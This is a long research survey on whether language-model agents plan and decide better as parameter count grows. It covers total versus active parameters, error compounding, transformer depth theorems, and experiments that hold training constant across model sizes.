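# Does planning and decision ability in language models grow with parameter count? Evidence from small, medium and large open and closed models

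## What is being compared: model size, planning and decision

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers now also connect these models to search functions, databases and code editors, and let them work through tasks with many steps, such as rebooking a traveler, fixing a bug or finding a meeting time that suits a whole department. The models that do this work range in size from under a billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, to more than a trillion. Larger models generally need more memory and more computing per word, so anyone who builds or buys such a system has reason to ask whether a larger model plans and chooses better, or whether the gains come from something else that developers tend to add along with size.

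### Parameters, total and active

A model's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers. Our World in Data's *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) defines the parameter count as the total number of learnable variables in a model. The model converts text into lists of numbers, then multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, layer after layer, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training means running a lot of text through the model and adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Heaven (2026), in *LLMs contain a LOT of parameters. But what's a parameter?*, compares parameters to dials and levers and says OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, usually written 175B.

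A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token, so a single parameter count describes its size. Many of the largest open models are instead mixtures of experts, which contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The total parameter count of such a model covers everything stored, while its active parameter count covers only what it uses for any one token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816B total and 42B active parameters, which means it uses about 5% of its parameters for any given token.

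*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that computation per token depends on the active parameter count. Memory use depends on the total count, because every expert has to be in memory whether or not the router selects it. For example, Meta runs Muse Spark Open on two desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Both machines are needed to hold the model, but they read only a small part of it for each token.

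Whether to treat total or active parameters as a mixture-of-experts model's "real" size is a judgment call, and it can change which models it is compared with. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) presents a model with 16B total and 2.8B active parameters and compares it mostly with models of 3B to 7B, on the grounds that their active counts are similar. Matching by total parameters would have meant comparing it with models of around 16B. Active parameters alone probably understate what a mixture-of-experts model can do. *What Broke & Why* rates a 30B model with 3B active parameters as having a higher capacity ceiling than a dense 14B model, although it needs less computing per token. It is safest to give both counts.

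### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and count them, and developers often put the number in the model's name anyway (the download page for Muse Spark Open carries the label "816B-A42B"). A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can't tell from the text they get back how many weights produced it. Developers mostly keep the number to themselves, for competitive reasons according to Heaven. Outside estimates can be imprecise, and Heaven's for Google's Gemini 3 ranges from one trillion to perhaps seven trillion.

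*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models alongside OpenAI's closed GPT-5. It lists parameter counts for the open-weight models, which range from 0.27B to 32B, but not for GPT-5. The comparison can show whether GPT-5 does better than a 26B model, but not how much larger GPT-5 is or whether it has more active parameters.

### What training adds after the first pass

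Parameter count also leaves out much of what makes a model useful as an agent. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550B total and 55B active parameters, describes the usual order of training. NVIDIA first trained the model on 20 trillion tokens of text, then post-trained it with worked examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good results) and distillation (in which a model learns from the outputs of other models). Post-training turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that follows instructions and uses tools. It changes the values of the weights but normally not their number, so two models of the same size can behave very differently.

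Many post-trained models write text for themselves, called reasoning tokens, before they answer or act. This practice is known as chain of thought or thinking. It uses computation, and a small model that writes several pages before each action may use more than a large model that acts at once. Testers therefore have to choose how much thinking to allow. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested each model at its highest available level of thinking. Other studies switch thinking off, so their results may not agree with those from *E-Bench*.

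### One episode

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it takes an action, receives the result and acts again until the task ends. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and step limit.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a test called τ-bench around loops of this kind, with a second language model playing the customer. In one airline episode, the customer wants to change a flight. The agent calls a tool to look up the reservation and finds that the ticket is basic economy. The airline policy in the agent's instructions doesn't allow changes to such tickets, so the agent refuses the request and offers to cancel the booking and make a new one. The customer accepts only the cancellation, and the agent calls another tool that marks the reservation as cancelled in the airline's database.

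*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. In the airline episode, planning includes deciding to look up the ticket before promising anything and to check the policy before changing the booking. Passing the right reservation number to the cancellation tool is execution. An agent can fail at either one alone. It might follow the right steps in the right order but cancel another customer's flight, or it might make every tool call correctly but change a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to change. The agent also makes a decision at every turn, when it picks one of the available actions, which include refusing and stopping.

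Researchers can measure planning and execution separately. Sinha and colleagues give the model a finished plan and measure only how long it can follow the plan without a mistake. *Plan-Bench* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests only planning, in models that read images. The model has to work out a sequence of actions for a physical scene, but nobody carries them out.

Exploration means trying options whose value is unknown in order to choose better later. The airline episode needs hardly any, because one lookup is enough to decide. It would need more if the customer had asked for the cheapest replacement flight and the agent had only ten searches. Each search of a new date might find a better fare or waste one of the ten, and the agent would eventually have to stop looking and book. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by itself, with a fixed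 budget of interactions.

Not all searching is exploration in this sense. In one of the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the agent must act on the unavailable songs in a user's favorites without being given their names or number. The agent clearly has to look them up, but it may act on only the first page of results and miss the rest, which is better described as a planning failure.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and its harness together. The harness can have a large effect. When Zheng and colleagues gave eleven models one extra tool, the ability to run Python code, every model improved on the same tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 68.8% to 81.1%, and from third place to first, with no change in its parameter count.

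### How the tests keep score

The most common measure is task success, the share of attempts that end in the required state. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that says it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. Scoring is often strict. Tasks from Zheng and colleagues require from 3 to 221 database changes, and an agent that gets any of them wrong receives no credit for the task.

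*AgentBoard* (2024) criticises the plain success rate for treating a nearly finished task and a barely started one as the same failure, and proposes a progress rate that rises from 0 to 1 as the agent approaches completion. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) measures partial progress by writing subgoals in ordinary language and having another language model judge which ones the agent met. An agent that found the basic economy ticket, correctly refused the change and then cancelled the wrong booking would score 0 on success and perhaps two thirds on progress. Partial credit helps distinguish between weak models that might otherwise all score zero, but it can also make them look closer to being useful than they are. *AgentBoard* acknowledges that it works less well on tasks where partial completion is hard to define.

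Step accuracy is the share of single steps done correctly. Sinha and colleagues judge each step from the result of the previous one, so an agent keeping a running total gets credit for adding a new figure correctly even if the earlier total was wrong. Task accuracy is stricter because it requires every step up to that point to be right. They use task accuracy to derive horizon length, the number of steps at which a model's chance of finishing without an error falls to a stated level, usually one half.

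Exploration needs another measure, regret, which is the reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) uses it for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options whose average rewards it has to discover. If one option gives an average reward of 0.9 and another 0.5, an agent that picks the worse one in four out of ten rounds has an expected regret of 4 × 0.4, or 1.6. Some regret is unavoidable while finding out which option is better. An agent that never explores may also have no regret by luck, so a single low figure is weak evidence of good exploration.

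The last complication is that the same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on another. Testers therefore run several trials and report the average success rate, the share of tasks solved at least once, or the share solved every time. Yao and colleagues introduced the every-time measure. In 2024 they found that agents built on models as strong as OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and that in a retail setting they solved less than a quarter of tasks in all eight trials. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial passes three in a row only about 42% of the time.

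Real results are a little better than that calculation suggests. Kimi K3, the best model in the main test by Zheng and colleagues, averaged 73.8% over three trials, solving 87.6% of tasks at least once and 58.8% every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, those last two figures would have been about 98% and 40%. The actual figures are closer together, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for Kimi K3 and others close to impossible.

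The choice of measure also changes how far apart two models seem to be. In the test, Kimi K3 led GLM-5.2 by 16 percentage points on the share of tasks solved at least once, and by 28 points on the share solved every time. A study that reports only one of these measures could make the gap look modest or dramatic.

### Size classes

Many studies group models by parameter count into classes such as small, medium and large, but these names have no fixed meaning. The dense models that Feng and colleagues call large have 27B to 31B parameters, while the French company Mistral calls a 24B model "Small." Mistral's "Large" model is about forty times that size, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in October in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. The meanings also change over time. GPT-3 was considered very large when it appeared in 2020, but Muse Spark Open stores more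 than four times as many parameters. A claim that small models can or can't plan therefore means little without a parameter range for "small."

### Trend, steadiness and cause

The question of whether planning and decision ability grows with parameter count has three parts. The first is whether larger models tend to score higher on tasks like the airline episode. An average across many models is enough to answer that.

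Another question is how consistent the trend is. Larger models could do better on average even if many of them lose to models half their size. It helps to compare models within a family, meaning those one developer releases in the same generation at several sizes, such as the Qwen3 models of 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B that Sinha and colleagues tested. The trend might hold within each family but not across families. It might also hold for execution but be much weaker for exploration.

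Whether size itself causes better planning is the hardest question to settle. Developers often give larger models more text and more careful post-training, and may build better harnesses for them. If a larger model plans better, its size may explain all of the improvement or very little of it. The cleanest test is to train models on the same data by the same method and vary only the number of parameters. This is expensive, and few of the models people use as agents were trained that way.

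## Theoretical reasons why size should or should not matter

Theory suggests where size might affect an agent's ability and how large the effect might be, but it can't settle how large the effect actually is. The best-known argument is a simple calculation of how small errors affect a long task.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that p stays the same throughout the task, that a mistake on one step has no bearing on the next, and that any mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting t steps right is p^t. To find the horizon length, Sinha and colleagues set p^t equal to the required success level s and solve for t, which gives ln(s)/ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm. With s at one half, the formula gives these horizons:

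| Step accuracy (p) | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Horizon length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | about 138 steps |

A larger model that raises step accuracy from 99% to 99.5% would hardly stand out on a test of single steps, where a half-point difference could easily be chance even with 1,000 questions. Over 100 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of finishing without an error by 24 percentage points, from 37% to 61%. It also doubles the horizon, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success. When accuracy is high, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so each halving of the error rate doubles it. Going from 99.5% to 99.75% would double it again, although the gain on a short test would be only a quarter of a point.

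An agent can handle only much shorter tasks when failures have serious consequences. If it has to finish 95% of its tasks, an agent with 99% step accuracy can manage only about five steps per task.

The formula doesn't include model size, though. It converts step accuracy into horizon length, so the case for larger models also depends on their making fewer errors per step. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may happen because larger models contain redundant internal circuits whose errors partly cancel out. When they tried to imitate this by combining several parallel outputs, they didn't get the same gains. Better post-training or a better tool might also halve the error rate, which would double the horizon too.

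### Errors that cluster and errors that agents repair

Real errors are rarely independent. Some tasks are harder than others, so errors are concentrated in the hard ones. Suppose an agent has 99.9% step accuracy on half of its tasks and 98% on the rest. Using the average of 98.95%, the formula predicts 12% success over 200 steps. The actual figure would be 42%, because the agent would finish most of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Kimi K3's scores over repeated trials suggested a mixture of this kind.

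Errors can also cluster within one attempt, because a mistake leaves wrong information in the context for later steps. Under strict scoring only the first mistake counts, so the horizon depends on the error rate when no earlier step has gone wrong. An error rate averaged over all steps includes the errors that cluster after the first mistake, so a horizon calculated from it will be too short.

Recovery from mistakes probably matters more. If an agent with step accuracy p notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, its rate of unrepaired errors falls to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent with 95% step accuracy that repairs four in five of its mistakes has about the same horizon as one with 99% accuracy that repairs none.

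Recovery can also hide a difference between models. If the 99% and 99.5% agents both repair nine mistakes in ten, they succeed on 90% and 95% of 100-step tasks, so the gap shrinks from 24 points to 5. The better agent's horizon is still twice as long, but this would show only on much longer tasks. The gap would be wider if larger models were also better at noticing their mistakes. Some mistakes can't be repaired, such as when an airline agent cancels the wrong booking and someone else takes the seat.

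### What a fixed number of layers can compute

The arithmetic treats each step as something a model gets right or wrong. A separate body of theory concerns which steps a model can compute at all before it writes its next token. Most current language models are transformers. In every layer of a transformer, each position in the text takes in information from other positions (attention), and the layer then transforms the result. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but the layers run one after another and their number is fixed, so a model with 32 layers does 32 rounds of computation per token, however hard the question is.

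*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the limits on what transformers can compute. Without reasoning tokens, and with realistic numerical precision, a transformer can only solve problems in the class TC0. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of simple gates (AND, OR, NOT and majority vote) whose number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer and whose number of gates grows only polynomially. This limit has been proved without relying on any unproved assumption.

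State tracking is hard for a model with a fixed number of layers. For example, a model might have to say where five cups end up after a long list of shuffles. The obvious method applies the shuffles one at a time, in order. A faster method combines neighboring shuffles in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, which takes about log2(n) rounds for n shuffles. That number grows slowly, but a long enough list will still need more rounds than the layers can carry out. Search has the same difficulty. To find out whether any chain of flights connects two cities, a model could work out which cities are within two flights of each other, then four, then eight, with each round depending on the last.

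It is only a conjecture that no cleverer shortcut exists. For state tracking, it rests on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) describes this assumption as widely believed. For finding routes, it is enough to assume that TC0 doesn't contain every problem solvable with a logarithmic amount of memory. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open question whether TC0 equals the apparently much larger class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

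The limit concerns inputs of unbounded length, but agents only process finite ones. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) therefore calculate how large a problem a given number of layers can handle. They prove that d layers are enough to track state over about 2^((d−9)/4) steps. This gives about 54 steps for 32 layers, as in Meta's 8B Llama model, and about 220,000 for 80 layers, as in the 70B version (their introduction gives figures about twice as high). For route finding, their formula gives 64 cities for 32 layers and about a billion for 80. However, the method needs n³ filler tokens for n cities, which is over 260,000 tokens for 64 cities, so the billion-city figure is only theoretical. The proofs also show only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

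Adding width, meaning more numbers at each position, helps much less with these problems than adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input length. They also trained small transformers on a version of the cup task. In their fits, about five extra layers doubled the length a model could handle, while doubling the width added only about seven steps to that length.

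The contrast between depth and width is sharper when measured in parameters, because the number of weights grows in proportion to depth but roughly with the square of width. Over the range tested, quadrupling the depth extended the reach from about 23 steps to over 300, while multiplying the width by eight, and the weights by roughly 64, extended it from about 9 to 30. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) similarly found that in models of 0.5 to 5 million parameters, each added layer roughly doubled the number of links a model could follow.

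*The Depth Delusion* (2026) argues that transformers should be wider rather than deeper, because the signals that adjust the weights during training persist through more layers in a wide model. This could be true even if extra layers make new computations possible, since those computations might still be hard to learn.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) studies a task in which a model looks up a value in one table, uses the result to look up a value in the next, and continues through L tables. It proves, without relying on unproven conjectures, that a model with L layers needs a size that grows polynomially with the input length, while one with L + 1 layers needs far fewer parameters. For very long inputs, one extra layer can therefore do as much as an enormous increase in width. At realistic lengths, the theorem doesn't rule out any practical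 model. With two layers and a million tokens, it excludes only models whose number of heads, head dimension and bits of precision multiply to about 1, which no one builds.

More parameters can sometimes compensate for missing layers. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that a single layer fails at a two-table lookup, but the proof applies only when the tables are large compared with the layer's parameters.

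### Reasoning tokens add rounds

A model can get more rounds of computation than it has layers by writing reasoning tokens. Each token it writes becomes input to another pass through all the layers, so a 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens gets up to 32,000 rounds without extra parameters. In the cup problem, it can write down the arrangement after every shuffle, so it only has to apply one shuffle at a time. An agent's loop helps in a similar way, since every tool result starts a new pass.

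The problems a transformer can solve depend heavily on how many reasoning tokens it generates. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer stays within TC0 if its reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If the reasoning can grow polynomially, a transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. This equivalence is unconditional, but it is an improvement on fixed depth only if TC0 is smaller than polynomial time, which is unproven. Chen and colleagues give an example that does not need this assumption, in which one layer and few parameters are enough to solve their chain of tables with chain of thought. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) adds that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before.

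In principle, a small model can make up for missing layers by writing a longer chain of thought, though it may have to be very long. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simplified kind of transformer, checking whether a string contains an even number of ones takes a chain of thought that grows in proportion to the string's length.

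Every written step is also another chance to make a mistake, so the earlier point about compounding errors applies here too. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point and then falls. The theorems above assume that the model executes each step perfectly, so they can't predict how often a 4B model would make a mistake in 10,000 tokens.

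### Arguments that lost their support in October 2026

None of these theorems relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and its stronger version, SETH, fell with it. Arguments that assumed either one have lost their support. For example, *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) used SETH to argue that designs faster than the transformer, whose computing time grows with the square of the input length, can't do certain document-comparison tasks. Any argument that planning must take exponential time because 3-SAT does now needs a different premise.

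The conclusions may still be true, as Lance Fortnow points out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). He adds that the new algorithm gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, which is closer to what a travel agent does. The algorithm won't speed up planning in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

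### What total and active parameters might each do

One account is that a model's total parameter count mainly limits how much it knows, and that how well it reasons depends more on its depth and active parameters. Airport codes, library functions and the usual terms of a basic economy ticket have to be stored in the weights, and more weights can hold more of them. Working through a chain of dependent steps depends instead on how many layers each token passes through and how much computation each layer does.

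The two kinds of limit are hard to separate in a dense model, but a mixture-of-experts model can ease one without easing the other. Adding experts lets it store more facts, while each token still passes through the same number of layers and uses the same number of experts. Muse Spark Open should therefore store about as many facts as a very large dense model, but in a long calculation it should start to fail at about the same point as a dense model with the same number of layers and 42B parameters, its active size. The extra experts would add little for an airline agent that is given the policy and the database, but more for a coding agent that relies on stored knowledge of an obscure library.

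This is plausible, but the theorems don't prove it. Merrill and Sabharwal say only that width might matter more than depth for knowledge-heavy problems. Knowledge and reasoning are also hard to separate, since a model that has stored many worked plans may recognize a problem instead of searching for a solution. And Sinha and colleagues found that larger models execute more steps correctly even when the prompt supplies both the plan and the facts, so storage can't be the only benefit of size. Their models were dense, however, so total and active parameters rose together, and the extra active parameters could explain the whole gain.

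### The Deterministic Horizon

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) quantifies how the number of steps a model can handle reliably relates to its size. The main test gives a model a row of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks for a series of swaps between neighbors that produces a target order. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and ranges from 1 to 60. The model writes out its steps, and a program checks whether the swaps lead to the target. The horizon is the depth at which accuracy falls to one half.

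The horizon was 19 and 20 steps for two models with 7B and 8B parameters, and 28 steps for two models with 70B and 72B. These results fit a curve in which the horizon grows with N^0.16, where N is the parameter count. On that curve, a model ten times larger would be reliable to about 1.4 times the depth, and doubling the horizon would take about 76 times as many parameters.

The exponent is too uncertain to rely on, because it comes from four open-weight models in two families and only two size bands, and many curves can fit two clusters of points. Guo and colleagues report that the square root of the model's width fits about as well as parameter count. The horizons also varied by more than a step between runs. Moving the two Llama figures by one standard deviation in opposite directions gives an exponent from 0.10 to 0.21, so a tenfold larger model might reach 1.3 to 1.6 times as deep.

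Size also predicted performance poorly outside those four models. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 31 steps, while the larger o3 reached 29. Access to tools made much more difference than size. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, a 7B Qwen model with an exact solver succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 28% for the 72B Qwen model without the solver.

These horizons are compatible with errors compounding at a constant rate per step. Horizons of 20 and 28 steps would then correspond to step accuracies of 96.6% and 97.6%, so the larger model's advantage would again be one percentage point per step. But Guo and colleagues argue that the error rate rises as the chain gets longer, because the model's attention spreads over more text. Their fit for GPT-4o starts at an error rate of 2% and adds 0.1 percentage points with every step, which gives a horizon of about 22 steps, compared with 35 at a constant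 2%.

This difference affects how much a larger model would help. If a larger model halved GPT-4o's starting error rate but left the rise in that rate unchanged, the horizon would go from 22 steps to about 29 instead of doubling. Even with no starting error, it would reach only about 37.

The cause of the rise is uncertain. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of it. Guo and colleagues also trained the 8B Llama model on 5,000 correct solutions, which improved it by only 0.9 points, and they take this as a sign that the architecture limits performance. But they tested only one small model with one modest training run, so it is still a guess that more training couldn't overcome this limit.

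### Where the accounts make different predictions

Long tasks should show whether a model's error rate stays constant or rises as the task goes on. If it stays constant, a model that makes half as many errors early on should last twice as long before failing, and the chance of success should fall by the same proportion with each added step. If it rises, the chance of success should fall by a larger proportion with each added step, and larger models should gain less than their early accuracy suggests. Testers can distinguish the two cases by reporting step accuracy at several points in a task.

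The depth theorems imply that, on problems with many dependent steps, the gap between small and large models should be wide when thinking is switched off and they have to answer at once, and narrower when they can write as much as they need first. Models with the same parameter count but different numbers of layers should also perform differently on these problems, at least with thinking switched off.

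The knowledge account predicts that the gap will narrow when the prompt supplies the facts and rules. It also predicts that, on long chains of steps, a mixture-of-experts model will perform more like a dense model of its active size than one of its total size. If total size predicted performance better even with all the facts supplied, the account would be wrong about what the extra experts do.

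## Experiments that hold training constant while size varies

A few studies come close to a clean test of size, in which the models share their data and training method and differ only in parameter count. Researchers can run this test in full with small networks trained from scratch. With agents, they usually hold only the final stage of training constant, applying it to existing models of different sizes.

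### Small transformers trained from scratch

A conventional chess program plans during the game by playing out many continuations and comparing where they lead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss and colleagues instead trained transformers of several sizes to choose moves without explicit search. "Amortized" means that the planning happens during training, so the network can pick a move directly from the position. This tests how much planning ability the weights can hold. However, a chess network plays only one game with fixed rules, so it differs greatly from a language model that books flights.

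Graph search is closer to what agents do, since finding a route means following links from one point to another. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) trained small transformers to search graphs, with a practically unlimited supply of examples so that a lack of data couldn't explain a failure. With the right mix of examples, the transformers did learn to search. They computed the set of points reachable from every point in the graph at once, and each layer enlarged these sets. The number of points a network could search therefore grew exponentially with its number of layers, much as the depth theorems suggest.

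However, larger graphs were harder to learn, and neither adding parameters nor letting the model write out its search step by step solved the problem. The theorems prove only that suitable weights exist, and here training failed to find them. Saparov and colleagues take this as a sign that scale won't produce robust search. That is a long extrapolation from small networks trained on a single task, but the experiments do show that more parameters can fail to help even when data is plentiful.

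*Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) follows up on this work by varying model size, data and training compute. It presents each graph's links as separate training examples instead of listing them in the prompt, so the model has to store the graph in its weights. As the title suggests, success depended on the kind of graph, so the effect of size probably also depends on what the model has to search.

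### Computer-use agents at 4B, 9B and 27B

The cleanest comparison of working agents comes from Microsoft. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fara-1.5*, trained three agents to operate a web browser. Each one looks at screenshots, writes a short thought, and then clicks, types or scrolls. The agents started from Qwen3.5 models with 4B, 9B and 27B parameters, and all three received the same training data, specifically to isolate the effect of size. Awadallah and colleagues ran each agent three times on three sets of web tasks. These are the success rates, in percent, with 95% confidence intervals:

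| Test | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 80.8 ± 2.3 | 86.6 ± 2.0 | 89.3 ± 1.8 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 57.3 ± 4.3 | 63.4 ± 4.3 | 72.3 ± 3.8 |
| WebTailBench v1.5 | 27.4 ± 2.8 | 32.3 ± 2.8 | 40.2 ± 3.0 |

Success rose with size on every test. The difference between 4B and 27B is far too large to be noise, but neighboring sizes are harder to tell apart. On Online-Mind2Web, the intervals for the 4B and 9B agents overlap, since the first goes up to 61.6% and the second starts at 59.1%. Awadallah and colleagues describe the intervals as small relative to the gaps, which is true between 4B and 27B but not between every pair of neighboring sizes.

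The apparent benefit of size again depends on the measure. Going from 4B to 27B parameters raised the success rate by the fewest percentage points on WebVoyager, the easiest test. But the failure rate fell most on that test, by 44%, compared with 35% on Online-Mind2Web and 18% on WebTailBench, the hardest.

The 27B agent probably outperformed the 9B agent because it was better at deciding what to do or at understanding what it read, although the experiment can't separate the two. More accurate clicking doesn't seem to explain the gain. Awadallah and colleagues also tested grounding, which means finding the item on a screenshot that matches a description. From 9B to 27B, grounding accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 1.6 points on three tests, while success on Online-Mind2Web rose by 8.9 points.

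The smaller agents also took more steps per task on average, mainly because they failed more often and failed attempts tended to run on, sometimes to the limit of 100 steps. The higher average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they planned less efficiently. On tasks that all three agents solved, they took about the same number of steps, but those are the easier tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how efficiently a 4B agent would work through a hard one.

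At every size, longer attempts succeeded less often. When attempts of the same length are compared, larger agents succeeded more often than smaller ones only on the longest attempts. This is roughly what compounding errors would produce, but it is weak evidence for them because hard tasks also take more steps.

Even in this experiment, training data and the starting model affected scores more than size did. Microsoft's previous agent, Fara-7B, scored 34.1% on Online-Mind2Web, while the new 4B agent, with better training data and a newer starting model, scored 57.3%. That 23-point gain is larger than the 15-point gap between the new 4B and 27B agents.

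### Research agents and active parameters

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, trained AgentFounder, a family of agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. Before the usual post-training, they trained the models on a large amount of synthetic text that imitates an agent's plans, tool calls and choices between possible next steps. Average accuracy rose steeply with size, from 20.4% at 1B parameters to 32.7% at 4B and 48.9% at 30B.

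The 30B model is a mixture of experts with about 3B active parameters, so it uses no more parameters per token than the 4B model. It still scored 16 points higher, so total parameters, not just active ones, seem to matter for this kind of agent. That is consistent with the idea that extra experts mainly store knowledge, because web research is easier for a model that already has some idea of the answer. But this is a single pair of models, which may also differ in their number of layers.

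The 30B agent also beat two larger models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (43.0%) and Kimi-K2 (29.6%). Training had a large effect at a fixed size. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the same 30B model with and without the added stage and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The added stage raised accuracy from 24.5% to 38.8% with one set of fine-tuning examples, but only from 26.9% to 31.4% with another.

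### Travel planning from 1.5B to 7B

The effect of size can also depend on the training method. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* using TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The agent looks up transport, hotels and other details with six search tools, then writes an itinerary. It succeeds only if the itinerary meets every requirement, including the budget, the traveler's preferences and common-sense rules such as not inventing facts.

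Wu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, which succeeded on 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.1% of the test. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger DeepSeek model raised these figures to 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%. The models then went through reinforcement learning on 1,000 synthetic requests, with four different ways of calculating the reward. The final success rates, in percent, were:

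| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Gain from 1.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for requirements met | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 29.7 points |
| Credit only for meeting whole groups of requirements | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 28.8 points |
| Credit only for complete success | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 27.1 points |
| Partial credit at first, complete success later | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 22.1 points |

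The 7B model scored highest under every reward, but its lead over the smallest model varied with the reward, from 22 to 30 points. The smaller models did best with the staged reward in the last row, and the 7B model did best with simple partial credit.

The training algorithm made an even larger difference. With GRPO, a standard method, the three models reached 30.1%, 48.2% and 62.8%, from smallest to largest. With ARPO, which explores more alternative actions during training, they reached 37.5%, 47.5% and 58.3%. The two smaller models used the second reward in these runs, and the 7B model used the first. The gap between the smallest and largest models was 33 points with GRPO and 21 with ARPO. A team that tuned its recipe on the 7B model and applied it to the 1.5B model would overestimate the effect of size.

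All three models scored near zero before this training because the task was too hard for them, so a comparison at that point would have shown no effect of size.

### Customer service and software repair at 8B and 32B

*Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Kuaishou, compares only two model sizes, Qwen3 8B and 32B, after the same fine-tuning. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, the 32B agent solved 55.2% and the 8B agent 38.2%. The gap was much smaller on τ-bench, the customer service test that includes the airline tasks. The 32B agent scored 59.8% in retail and 37.5% in the airline setting, compared with 54.8% and 32.0% for the 8B agent.

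The team's own figures only weakly support its conclusion that the smaller model gained more from the training. Compared with Qwen's released versions, the 8B model gained 20 points on the airline tasks and the 32B model gained 17.5. On the retail tasks, both gained between 19 and 20. On SWE-bench, the 8B model gained 30 points and the 32B model gained either 32 or 36, depending on which of the report's two scores for the released 32B model is used. The 8B model's relative improvement on SWE-bench looks large mainly because it started at only 8%.

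In another experiment, the team gave the same fine-tuning data to an 8B model already trained to reason at length. Almost all of its scores fell to zero because it wrote so much before each action that it ran out of room to finish the task.

### Trained small models against untrained large ones

A small model with special training can also beat a far larger model without it. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to choose tools from a catalog of 1,419. The model first splits a request into substeps, because a request for a flight and a hotel, for example, needs at least two tools. For each substep, a search program looks for matching tools and the model picks one of the results.

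The three trained models chose exactly the right set of tools for 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5% of requests. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, which was not trained for this task, did so for 30.6% at best, although it has 402B total parameters, more than 200 times as many as the smallest trained model.

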